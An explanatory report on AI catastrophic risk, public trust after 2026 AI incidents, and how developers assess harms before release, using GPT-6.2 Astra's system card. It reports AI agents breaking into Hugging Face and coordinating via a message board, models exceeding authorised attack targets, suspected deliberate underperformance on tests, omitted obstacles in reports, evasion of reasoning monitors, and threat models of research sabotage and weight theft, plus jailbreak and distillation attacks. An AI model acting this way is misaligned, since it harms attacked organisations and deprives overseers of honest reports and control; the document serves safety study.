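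Chan and colleagues are fairly confident that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, but much less confident about what follows. They say that an intelligence explosion "could" happen and that automating AI research could severely increase the risk of losing control, but they also say that much remains uncertain, and they give no probability of catastrophe. There is already some sign of acceleration. According to thezvi in *AI #193*, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that "dramatically accelerated progress" may be imminent.

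All of this would happen inside companies, so withholding a model from the public would not prevent it. Chan told reporters that many internal models run without the safeguards that customers' versions have (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a detailed case against these fears in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Factory owners needed some 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Organisations adopt new tools even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. On this view, people will have time to notice and correct problems after a more capable model is released.

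They also distinguish intelligence from power. A system can cause a catastrophe only if it has the means to, and the people who deploy it have good reasons to limit its permissions, monitor it and keep a way to switch it off. They think the scenario in which a system seizes power by outwitting everyone is speculative and a poor basis for policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often cannot tell good requests from bad. An email asking someone to open a link might be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and why. They say the main defences against misuse should therefore be outside the model, in email filters, software updates and, for biology, checks on DNA orders. They also warn that restricting powerful models to a few companies would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on those companies' security.

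Events in 2026 support parts of this argument. AI adoption is still uneven. According to thezvi, Dean Ball of OpenAI said in November that he occasionally meets Fortune 100 companies that do not use coding agents. When Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a software project, an ordinary human reviewer rejected it.

Other events count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without society having adopted them, and OpenAI let its tests continue after several warnings, even though it had strong reasons to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised donations by about three times as much as professional canvassers did, though at most £1 was at stake.

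The two sides disagree most about whether AI research is an exception to slow adoption. An AI company is the first user of its own model and needs nobody's permission to rely on it. At Anthropic, the share of research that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in about five months. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that experiments still take time and chips, and Chan and colleagues accept that point.

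### Doubts about current methods

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the physical world, lasting memory and a real ability to plan. He has also argued that their errors accumulate. If each word has a 0.1% chance of sending an answer irretrievably wrong, a 1,000-word answer has only a 37% chance of staying on course. But newer models often notice a mistake and go back to fix it, so an error need not be irretrievable. If errors always accumulated in the way LeCun describes, Mythos Preview would have been very unlikely to find the flaw in HAWK after 60 hours of work.

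The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks imitate patterns in their training data and fail unpredictably on unfamiliar problems. The evidence that models are unreliable is still good. Mythos 5.2 misjudged which of its biological ideas were new, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can do. But mathematical discoveries in 2026 make it harder to argue that models only repeat what they have seen.

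If LeCun and Marcus are right, a superhuman AI that nobody can stop is further away. Their arguments are less reassuring about smaller disasters, because an agent does not need human-level understanding to break into a hospital's network. Marcus himself signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

### What experts' probabilities can and cannot support

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament in which AI experts debated with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

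| Who answered | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.4% |
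| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% |

The researchers' median estimate for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice their median for extinction from AI by any route, even though the second includes the first. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording alone seems to account for the difference. Opinions within each group also varied widely. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or higher. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

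Individuals' estimates are even harder to compare. Hinton said in 2024 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years, while LeCun has put the risk below 0.01%. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who long expected gradual progress, gave no figure when he warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

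Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI and no tested theory of it. The trial with novices was a rare chance to check forecasts on a related question. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without a language model and 27% with one. The actual figures were 6.6% without and 5.2% with.

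The estimates show that many well-informed people consider the danger real, which makes it hard to justify treating the risk as zero. But a developer cannot use them to determine whether the risk is 1% or 10%, and most cover all future AI rather than any particular release. To decide whether to delay, a developer needs to know how much the extra safety work would reduce the risk.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk* (2025), the median expert put the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. With safeguards on models and compulsory checks on DNA orders, the 1.5% estimate fell to 0.4%. A separate test suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by early 2025. But in the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices using AI models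 that included o3 completed the core tasks no more often than those without AI.

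## Do failures cost AI the public's trust, and does that matter?

Few people can check an expert's estimate of the risk of catastrophe or a developer's safety tests, so most have to decide whom to believe. Failures like the break-ins of 2026 could make them less willing to trust AI, but "trust in AI" can mean several things. A nurse might trust a chatbot to summarise her notes, distrust the company that built it, and have no faith in the officials who are supposed to supervise that company.

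Many Americans distrust AI, the businesses that use it and the political parties that would handle it. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 58% had little or no trust in AI. In May, only 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). In October, 49% trusted neither political party to handle AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

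The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude towards a person or company, while trustworthiness is a quality they have, which depends on their competence, honesty and reliability. O'Neill argues that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest, judging each for a particular task. She considers more trust a poor aim, because anyone who trusts a fraudster has made a mistake. On this view, a fall in trust after a failure is a loss only if people come to think worse of the system than it deserves.

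### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random, and excludes polls that anyone can sign up to answer. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. The table shows four of them and an earlier survey from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026).

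| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Choice offered | Negative | Positive | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | 17 Feb–20 March | 1,330 | Negative or positive impact on the country over 10 years | 42% | 17% | 32% |
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% | Not offered |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | More harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
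| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 Oct | 2,545 | Bad or good for society | 57% | 42% | Not offered |

Most of the gap between Gallup's 39% in May and the 57% in October probably comes from the form of the question rather than a change in opinion, because many people choose a middle answer when they can. Quinnipiac's March poll is a fairer comparison with October, since it also offered no middle answer, and its negative share was only two points lower.

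Wording matters as much in polls about extreme risks. In September, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that AI could threaten human survival, and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. A month later, 33% said in an ABC, Post and Ipsos poll that there was a "high risk" of human extinction. These results are compatible, since a person can be concerned about a risk without thinking it is high.

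In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% called AI's development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Few people want to stop AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, people preferred slowing AI down to stopping it, partly because most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Although 57% of the ABC/Post/Ipsos sample thought AI was bad for society, 50% thought it was good for them personally.

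### Whether the 2026 incidents caused a fall

Public attitudes toward AI had already worsened when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In Gallup's polling, the share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in May 2026, while trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 31% to 27%. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 55% said AI was likely to harm them, 11 points more than a year earlier (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) dates the peak of trust in the AI industry to October 2025.

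Polls taken after July show little further movement on several questions. In early May, YouGov found that 71% thought AI was advancing too fast. Three weeks later it found 65%, or 74% excluding the 12% who gave none of the three main answers. AP-NORC's October figure of 64% was therefore no higher than before the incidents, and perhaps lower. Demand for regulation was also flat. In the spring, 65% told Annenberg that the government had done too little, and in October two-thirds told ABC, the Post and Ipsos much the same. Reuters/Ipsos found that about the same share of Americans feared a loss of control over AI in autumn 2026 as in August 2025.

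In late July, Ipsos (2026) asked people whom they would trust to write news reports, as it had a year earlier. The share who chose humans, rather than AI or humans using AI, fell from 59% to 55%. If the public had turned against AI in general, that share should have risen.

Other evidence suggests that public opinion of AI worsened, but the change may not have lasted. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports rising concern in a poll taken on 18–21 September, just after several AI leaders called for a slowdown. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that favourable views of AI then rose from 42% in September to 46% on 1–5 October, while unfavourable views fell from 51% to 45%.

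Navigator's earlier figures make this rise look more like a recovery. Among Republicans, favourable views exceeded unfavourable ones by 17 points in December 2025, fell one point behind by September, and were 15 points ahead in October. The recovery followed a summit at which President Trump argued that AI companies should regulate themselves, so Republicans may have been following their president rather than reassessing the technology.

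AI use kept growing, and Navigator found that 56% of Americans used AI weekly in October, up seven points since December. O'Neill has warned against relying too heavily on polls about trust, because people often keep using institutions they claim to distrust. But use is also an imperfect measure of trust, since an employee may use a chatbot because her manager insists.

The polls rule out a large and lasting collapse in trust, but trust may still have fallen slightly or briefly. They also cannot separate the effect of the incidents from that of other causes, such as worry about jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that this worry appears throughout its research on AI, and CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about AI in other ways. The worry predates the incidents. In August 2025, 71% of 4,446 adults feared that AI would put too many people out of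 work permanently, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025).

A pollster could settle much of this by asking the same people the same questions before and after 21 July. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two rounds of one survey, the second of which ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's announcement. A third round would give a clean comparison, but with about 1,300 new people in each round, chance could produce a difference of nearly four points. Interviewing the same people again would reduce that error. The pollster should also ask who had heard of the break-in, because a fall in trust among only those people would suggest that the break-in was the cause, rather than jobs or electricity bills. Companies could add daily records of cancelled subscriptions.

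### Slovic's claim that trust is easier to lose than to gain

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is fragile. He asked 103 students to rate how much each of 45 imaginary news events would change their trust in the managers of a local nuclear plant. The students said bad events, such as a cover-up, would change their trust much more than good ones, such as a year without safety problems.

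Slovic gave several reasons. An accident happens at a definite time and makes the news, whereas safe operation mostly means that nothing happens. People also tend to find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Once they distrust a company, they avoid dealing with it and so miss any evidence that it has improved.

It can also be reasonable to lose more trust after an accident than one gains after a quiet year. Suppose that a careful operator has a serious accident in 1% of years and a careless one in 10%. An accident then multiplies the odds that the operator is careless by ten, while a quiet year multiplies the odds that it is careful by only 1.1, because even careless operators have mostly quiet years. It would take about 24 quiet years in a row to cancel out one accident.

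Later studies found that the effect is less general than Slovic suggested. His bad events tended to be more specific than his good ones, which may have given them more influence. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon found in a 2004 study of genetically modified food that people's existing attitudes strongly influenced how they took good and bad news about it. Someone who already trusts a company can dismiss an accident as bad luck. Navigator's results also fit the theory poorly, because Republicans regained most of their lost goodwill in a month. However, favourability is a looser attitude than trust, and Slovic was describing trust earned slowly, not through a president's endorsement.

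### How one accident can affect a whole industry

In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues, including Slovic, proposed a theory called the social amplification of risk to explain why some small accidents have very large effects. News of an accident passes through journalists, scientists, campaigners, officials and friends, and each of them can make it seem more or less serious. People who hear the news may then stop buying the product, sue or demand new laws, and the effects can spread to companies that had nothing to do with the accident. An accident has the most effect when it suggests that the experts do not understand their own technology.

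Their standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. It released little radiation and caused no confirmed deaths, but it was followed by stricter rules and stronger opposition to nuclear power. In a 1992 comparison of 128 hazards, Ortwin Renn and colleagues found that public responses were more closely related to how many people a hazard had exposed than to how much harm it had done.

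Critics object that no public reaction could prove the theory wrong, since a strong reaction can be explained as someone amplifying the risk and a weak one as someone playing it down. It is also hard to separate the effects of an accident from those of other causes. American power companies had been cancelling reactors for several years before Three Mile Island, partly because of rising costs and slower growth in demand for electricity.

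Some events of 2026 follow the pattern Kasperson described. The Hugging Face break-in led other developers to search their own records and California to sue OpenAI. In November, a narrow result about encryption grew into a rumour that AI had broken RSA. The reaction among officials and companies was much larger than any change in the polls.

### The Cutter polio vaccine, 1955

On 12 April 1955, the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine within hours of hearing that it had worked in a huge trial. The vaccine consisted of poliovirus killed with formaldehyde, but some batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, still contained live virus. According to the vaccine researcher Paul Offit, these batches caused about 40,000 mild cases of polio, permanently paralysed 164 people and killed 10. Most of those paralysed were unvaccinated people who had caught the virus from vaccinated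 children.

The government had dropped some of its checks to move from the trial to mass production. For the trial, the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government had all tested each batch, and each manufacturer had to make 11 safe batches in a row. Neither rule applied after licensing. Cutter had found live virus in about a third of its batches and thrown them away without telling the government, which had not required it to. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had seen the vaccine paralyse monkeys and warned her superiors, but the licensing committee never heard about it.

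Cutter withdrew its vaccine after two weeks, and in early May the government suspended the whole vaccination programme. It restarted the programme within weeks, with stricter tests and a larger staff to supervise manufacturers. Other companies' vaccines returned, though Cutter's never did, and American polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to under 6,000 in 1957. In 1958 a jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but still required it to pay damages, an early step towards strict liability.

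As in recent AI failures, the people in charge weakened their checks just as many more people became exposed to the product, and staff saw warning signs that did not reach those who could have acted on them. The vaccine's recovery is a weaker guide to AI. Parents were terrified of polio and could see that the vaccine prevented it. Investigators traced the harm to one company within weeks, and the government could then test every later batch for live virus. No comparable test can clear an AI model of dangerous behaviour. AI developers also use similar training methods, so a failure at one is better evidence about the others than Cutter's was about its competitors.

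### The Cruise robotaxi collision, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. They tried to show the full video over a poor internet connection but did not mention the dragging, according to a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and its chief executive resigned. The company later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. In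 December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

The rest of the industry survived, and Cruise's main rival, Waymo, was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week by October 2024. Surveys by the American Automobile Association also show no lasting rise in fear. The share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars was 68% in early 2023, before the collision, 66% a year later and 61% in 2025. Most of the recent rise in fear came before the best-known accident, as it did with AI in 2026.

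Cruise would probably have faced an investigation even if it had been candid, but its concealment gave regulators a second reason to act. This supports O'Neill's view that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. By that standard, Google's four-month silence about its agents' break-ins put trust at greater risk than OpenAI's prompt announcement did.

Cruise is an imperfect comparison because it needed a permit that California could take away, while an AI developer can usually keep selling its model after an accident. When General Motors gave up on Cruise, it also blamed the cost of expanding the business and growing competition. The two industries that recovered are a biased sample too. Passenger airships never returned after the *Hindenburg* fire of 1937, although aeroplanes were already replacing them.

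### What public distrust costs and what it protects

People who distrust AI may avoid systems that would help them, such as a tool that detects cancer more reliably than their doctor. There is little sign of this on a large scale, because the share of Americans who never use AI has stayed at about 22% since December. In a March YouGov poll, 62% of people who had seen others use AI but had never tried it expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47% of Americans overall. Distrust may keep these people from trying AI, or trying it may reassure people, but the poll does not show which.

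Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, could do more to slow the industry. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people, 57% said they would oppose one in their community and 14% were happy to have one nearby (Reuters, 2026). Developers had 1,062 projects planned at the time, more than were already operating. In October, 72% of the ABC/Post/Ipsos sample opposed a local data centre, but the two polls may have offered different answer choices, so it is uncertain whether opposition grew.

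Safer models would remove little of this opposition, because data centres would use just as much power to run them. Respondents to Quinnipiac's March poll mainly objected to electricity costs, water use and noise, and 77% of those in the Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI would make electricity more expensive.

Demand for regulation is more closely connected to safety. Most Americans wanted slower development well before the 2026 incidents. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) found that in July 2023, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate it. The think tank that commissioned the poll favours caution, but later polls by neutral organisations point the same way. Even among people who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43% told Annenberg that the government had done too little.

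Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called this distrust of self-regulation "appropriate" in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Later events support her, notably OpenAI's sycophantic update and the warnings the company missed before the Hugging Face break-in. People who took its assurances at face value would have been wrong. Many Americans also seem to trust AI task by task, as O'Neill recommends. The share who have used a major AI tool has risen from 50% in November 2024 to 72%, yet fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on matters such as loans or parole without human supervision, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*.

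Distrust does harm when people cannot tell a careful company from a careless one. Navigator found that 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman and 83% with Dario Amodei, so few are likely to follow the differences between their companies' safety policies. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to describe how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers cannot tell them apart. Suppose that customers would pay $30 a month for a well-tested assistant and $10 for a badly tested one, but cannot tell which is which. If half of the assistants are well tested, customers will pay about $20 for any of them. A careless developer with costs of $8 makes a profit, while a careful one with costs of $22 loses money and eventually gives up, leaving only the badly tested product.

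To avoid this, customers need evidence that does not depend on the company's word. In Slovic's experiment, the only good news that greatly increased trust was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the nuclear plant down. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who would probably earn more public trust if they had the power to stop a release.

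## How are harms assessed before release?

Developers follow roughly this sequence: they list the ways a system could do harm, test what it can do and what it tends to do, try to break it, estimate how much it would help an attacker, and test the safeguards. They then compare the results with thresholds to decide whether to release the system. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November with the flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, covers most of these steps.

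### Listing the possible harms

A developer begins by writing out how the system could cause harm, including who would act, what they would need and whom they would hurt. Security engineers call this threat modelling. It produces a list of scenarios to test and relies on the list's writers being able to think of the harms that matter.

GPT-6.2 Astra is good enough at AI research that OpenAI considered how it might damage that research. Passages of the system card that thezvi quotes describe how the model might alter the code that scores experiments, generate unsuitable training data, plant weaknesses in research software or mislead staff about a result. Each of these actions could look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, yet weaken the safety measures on later models. In another scenario, the model obtains passwords or a copy of model weights and runs without permission.

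Developers often add a harm to their pre-release assessments only after it has happened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section on unintended communication between agents. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had used a message board to organise the attack on Hugging Face.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability evaluation scores a model on a set of tasks. OpenAI used five tasks to rate GPT-6.2 Astra for self-improvement. The model had to find out why some of OpenAI's experiments had failed, write a faster version of a small program for an OpenAI chip, cut the time it takes to train a small language model, improve a trained model on a fixed budget, and build prediction models from competition data. Thezvi describes the gain on the training-time task as a "huge jump".

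Such scores are reliable only if the tasks resemble the real activity and the testers drew out the model's full ability. Neither is certain, and different tests of the same model can give conflicting results. In biology, the model scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for the High level and slightly higher on its tests for the more serious Critical level. The company Sequitur Research found large improvements, while two outside experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised some tests and deliberately underperformed. A simpler explanation is that the testers measured different skills. In that case, OpenAI would have to decide which skill matters most to an attacker.

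The outside testers' results on cyberattacks are easier to reconcile. AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra among the most capable models, and Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Both findings can be right if GPT-6 Astra was already near the top.

### Testing what a model tends to do

A propensity evaluation measures how often a model behaves badly in situations that testers have built. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

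The rates of misbehaviour that a 0% test result can rule out depend on the number of runs. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A hundred clean runs therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%. A tester would need roughly 70,000 clean runs to rule out a rate of about one in 23,500, the rate at which Anthropic's agents broke into real organisations.

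The calculation is also valid only if test runs resemble real use. If the developer trained the model on similar tasks, a good result may show only that the model learned those tasks. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised it to explain which tests it had built after training. It added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

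### Red-teaming

Red-teamers search for failures that the standard tests miss. Their work produces examples, such as a prompt that gets past the model's refusals, but rarely a reliable failure rate, because testers choose attacks that are likely to succeed rather than ones that represent ordinary use. Finding nothing is reassuring only if the red team had as much skill and time as real attackers will have.

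OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were less resistant to jailbreaks than before. In response, it adjusted the threshold at which they refuse high-risk requests, but thezvi says this only partly fixed the problem.

Developers can automate some of the attacks they use to test a model. In adversarial distillation, an attacker trains a second model on a stronger model's answers, copying its abilities without its safeguards. The copy learns more if the attacker can also extract the stronger model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks extracted this reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. These results cover only the attacks OpenAI tried, and a determined competitor may invent others.

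### Measuring uplift

Uplift studies test whether a model would help an attacker by comparing people who have the model with people who do not, as the trial by Hong and colleagues did with novices in a laboratory. A model's high score on a virology test does not establish this, because an attacker might find the same information with a search engine. If, for example, 12% of participants succeed with the model and 8% without it, the uplift is 4 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Applying that figure to a real threat assumes that volunteers behave like attackers and that the comparison group has the tools attackers would otherwise use.

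The tools a new model is compared with can decide the result. Suppose a developer will not release a model that adds more than 10 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, and each of five successive models raises that chance by 3 points over the one before. If the developer compares each model only with the one before, all five pass, although together they add 15 points. OpenAI's 2025 framework avoids this in biology by comparing each model with the tools available in 2021. By contrast, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that assessors of open models should ask what a release adds to the risk from existing technology. This measures the effect of one release more fairly, but someone still has to track the total risk added by successive releases.

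### Testing the safeguards

Most dangerous-capability tests run with the safeguards weakened or off, so the developer must also test the version that customers will use. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared the same underlying model. One had OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, one had neither the filters nor the model's own trained refusals, and others had the full set of safeguards.

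SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a fault that a test of the finished product would have missed. When researchers asked for help evading the screening of DNA orders, an early version of the model with its filters off rarely refused, although GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests under similar conditions. The versions with full safeguards refused every time, so the filters were working. But the model's own refusals were supposed to be a second layer of protection, and that layer was largely missing for these requests.

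SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the corrected model refused every request on the task. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. This is good evidence that outside testing can change a model before release. However, the repair may be incomplete, because a model that refuses every request in one test may still answer a differently worded request.

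### Comparing the results with thresholds

A threshold turns many test results into a category that triggers an action. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a model at either level, and also while it develops a Critical model.

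EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the ratings in the new card. The table's last column summarises what each of Astra's ratings means in the 2025 framework.

| Capability | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Rough meaning of Astra's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical | Can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help |
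| Biological and chemical | High | High | Can help people with basic training create known threats |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High | As useful to each OpenAI researcher as a very good mid-career engineer |

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has released at the High level for self-improvement. This rating system assumes that the thresholds are in the right places and that tests can show which side a model is on. The descriptions of the levels contain no numbers, so staff must use judgement to turn a test score into a rating. OpenAI may release even a Critical model if it considers the safeguards sufficient.

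### The decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-6.2 address both misuse by criminals and unauthorised actions by the model during legitimate work. The company expanded its monitoring for such actions and strengthened containment during training. It also planned to offer a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, but only to a small group approved for the Daybreak Red programme.

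PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* came to the harsher conclusion that OpenAI had put on open sale capabilities comparable to those of its most capable cybersecurity model, which it had restricted to vetted teams two weeks before the launch because of the risk. OpenAI can answer that the public version refuses much of what the approved teams may ask for. But that defense depends on users being unable to bypass the refusals, and resistance to jailbreaks is one of the areas in which the model got worse.

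According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra regressed in other ways besides omitting known obstacles from its reports more often. In some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated. Thezvi sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to fix the evasion, and warns that monitoring written reasoning may soon be of little use where it matters.

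None of the three thresholds measures whether a model reports honestly or can hide its intentions from a monitor, so OpenAI had to use its judgement to weigh these faults. It had done the same when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called that decision a trade-off (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the launch, describes two safety reviews that a model must pass, one before it moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Outsiders tested GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI alone decided whether their results were good enough. Its 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements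 if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

### Estimating the size of a risk

To decide whether another month of testing is worthwhile, a developer needs an estimate of the potential damage, which ratings such as High and Critical don't provide. A simple model of cyberattacks estimates damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the share of attempts that succeed and the damage from each success. The figures below are invented.

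| | Without the model | With the model, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Attempts by each attacker in a year | 20 | 40 |
| Success rate | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Successful attacks in a year | 400 | 1,440 |
| Damage in a year | $200 million | $720 million |

The model adds $520 million of damage a year. Each factor at most doubles, but together they multiply the damage by 3.6. If safeguards stopped three-quarters of the attackers from using the model, and the experienced ones among them carried on as before while the newcomers gave up, damage would fall to $330 million, of which the release would account for $130 million. A developer could compare the $390 million saved each year with the cost of the safeguards.

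The result is only as accurate as the guesses behind it. If the success rate with the model were 6% instead of 3%, the damage without safeguards would be $1.44 billion. If defenders used the same model to fix their software and cut the rate to 1.5%, the damage would be $360 million. An average also gives little information about rare disasters. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $100 billion attack adds $100 million to the expected damage, but nobody can estimate that chance well from past attacks.

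*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied this method in much more detail. The researchers modeled nine kinds of attack and divided each into steps. Experts estimated how an AI system's scores on two hacking tests would change the number of attackers, how many attempts they made, how likely they were to succeed and how much harm they caused. The team added estimates from language models acting as experts, then ran many simulations to combine the uncertainties. The link between test scores and real attacks still rests on opinion, but each estimate is stated separately, so critics can dispute a single number instead of the whole conclusion.

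### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It explains why test results show that a release is safe, whereas a system card can list a hundred results and leave readers to work that out. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to produce safety cases. OpenAI says it introduced them in 2026 as part of a process that has slowed its releases.

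A hypothetical safety case for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra might start from the claim that selling it will not cause a serious rise in cyberattacks. Three smaller claims could support this:

- The model and its filters refuse the most dangerous requests. The evidence would come from red-teaming.
- If someone gets past the refusals, monitors catch them before they do serious damage. The evidence would come from staged attacks on the live service.
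- Nobody can steal the weights and remove the safeguards. The evidence would come from a security audit.

A reviewer can then challenge each step of the argument. Suppose the refusals fail against 5% of attacks and the monitors miss 10%. If the two fail independently, only 0.5% of attacks get past both. If every attack that defeats the refusals also evades the monitors, 5% get past both, ten times as many. A card that reported the two rates separately would not show whether the failures overlap, but in a safety case developers have to state which assumption they make.

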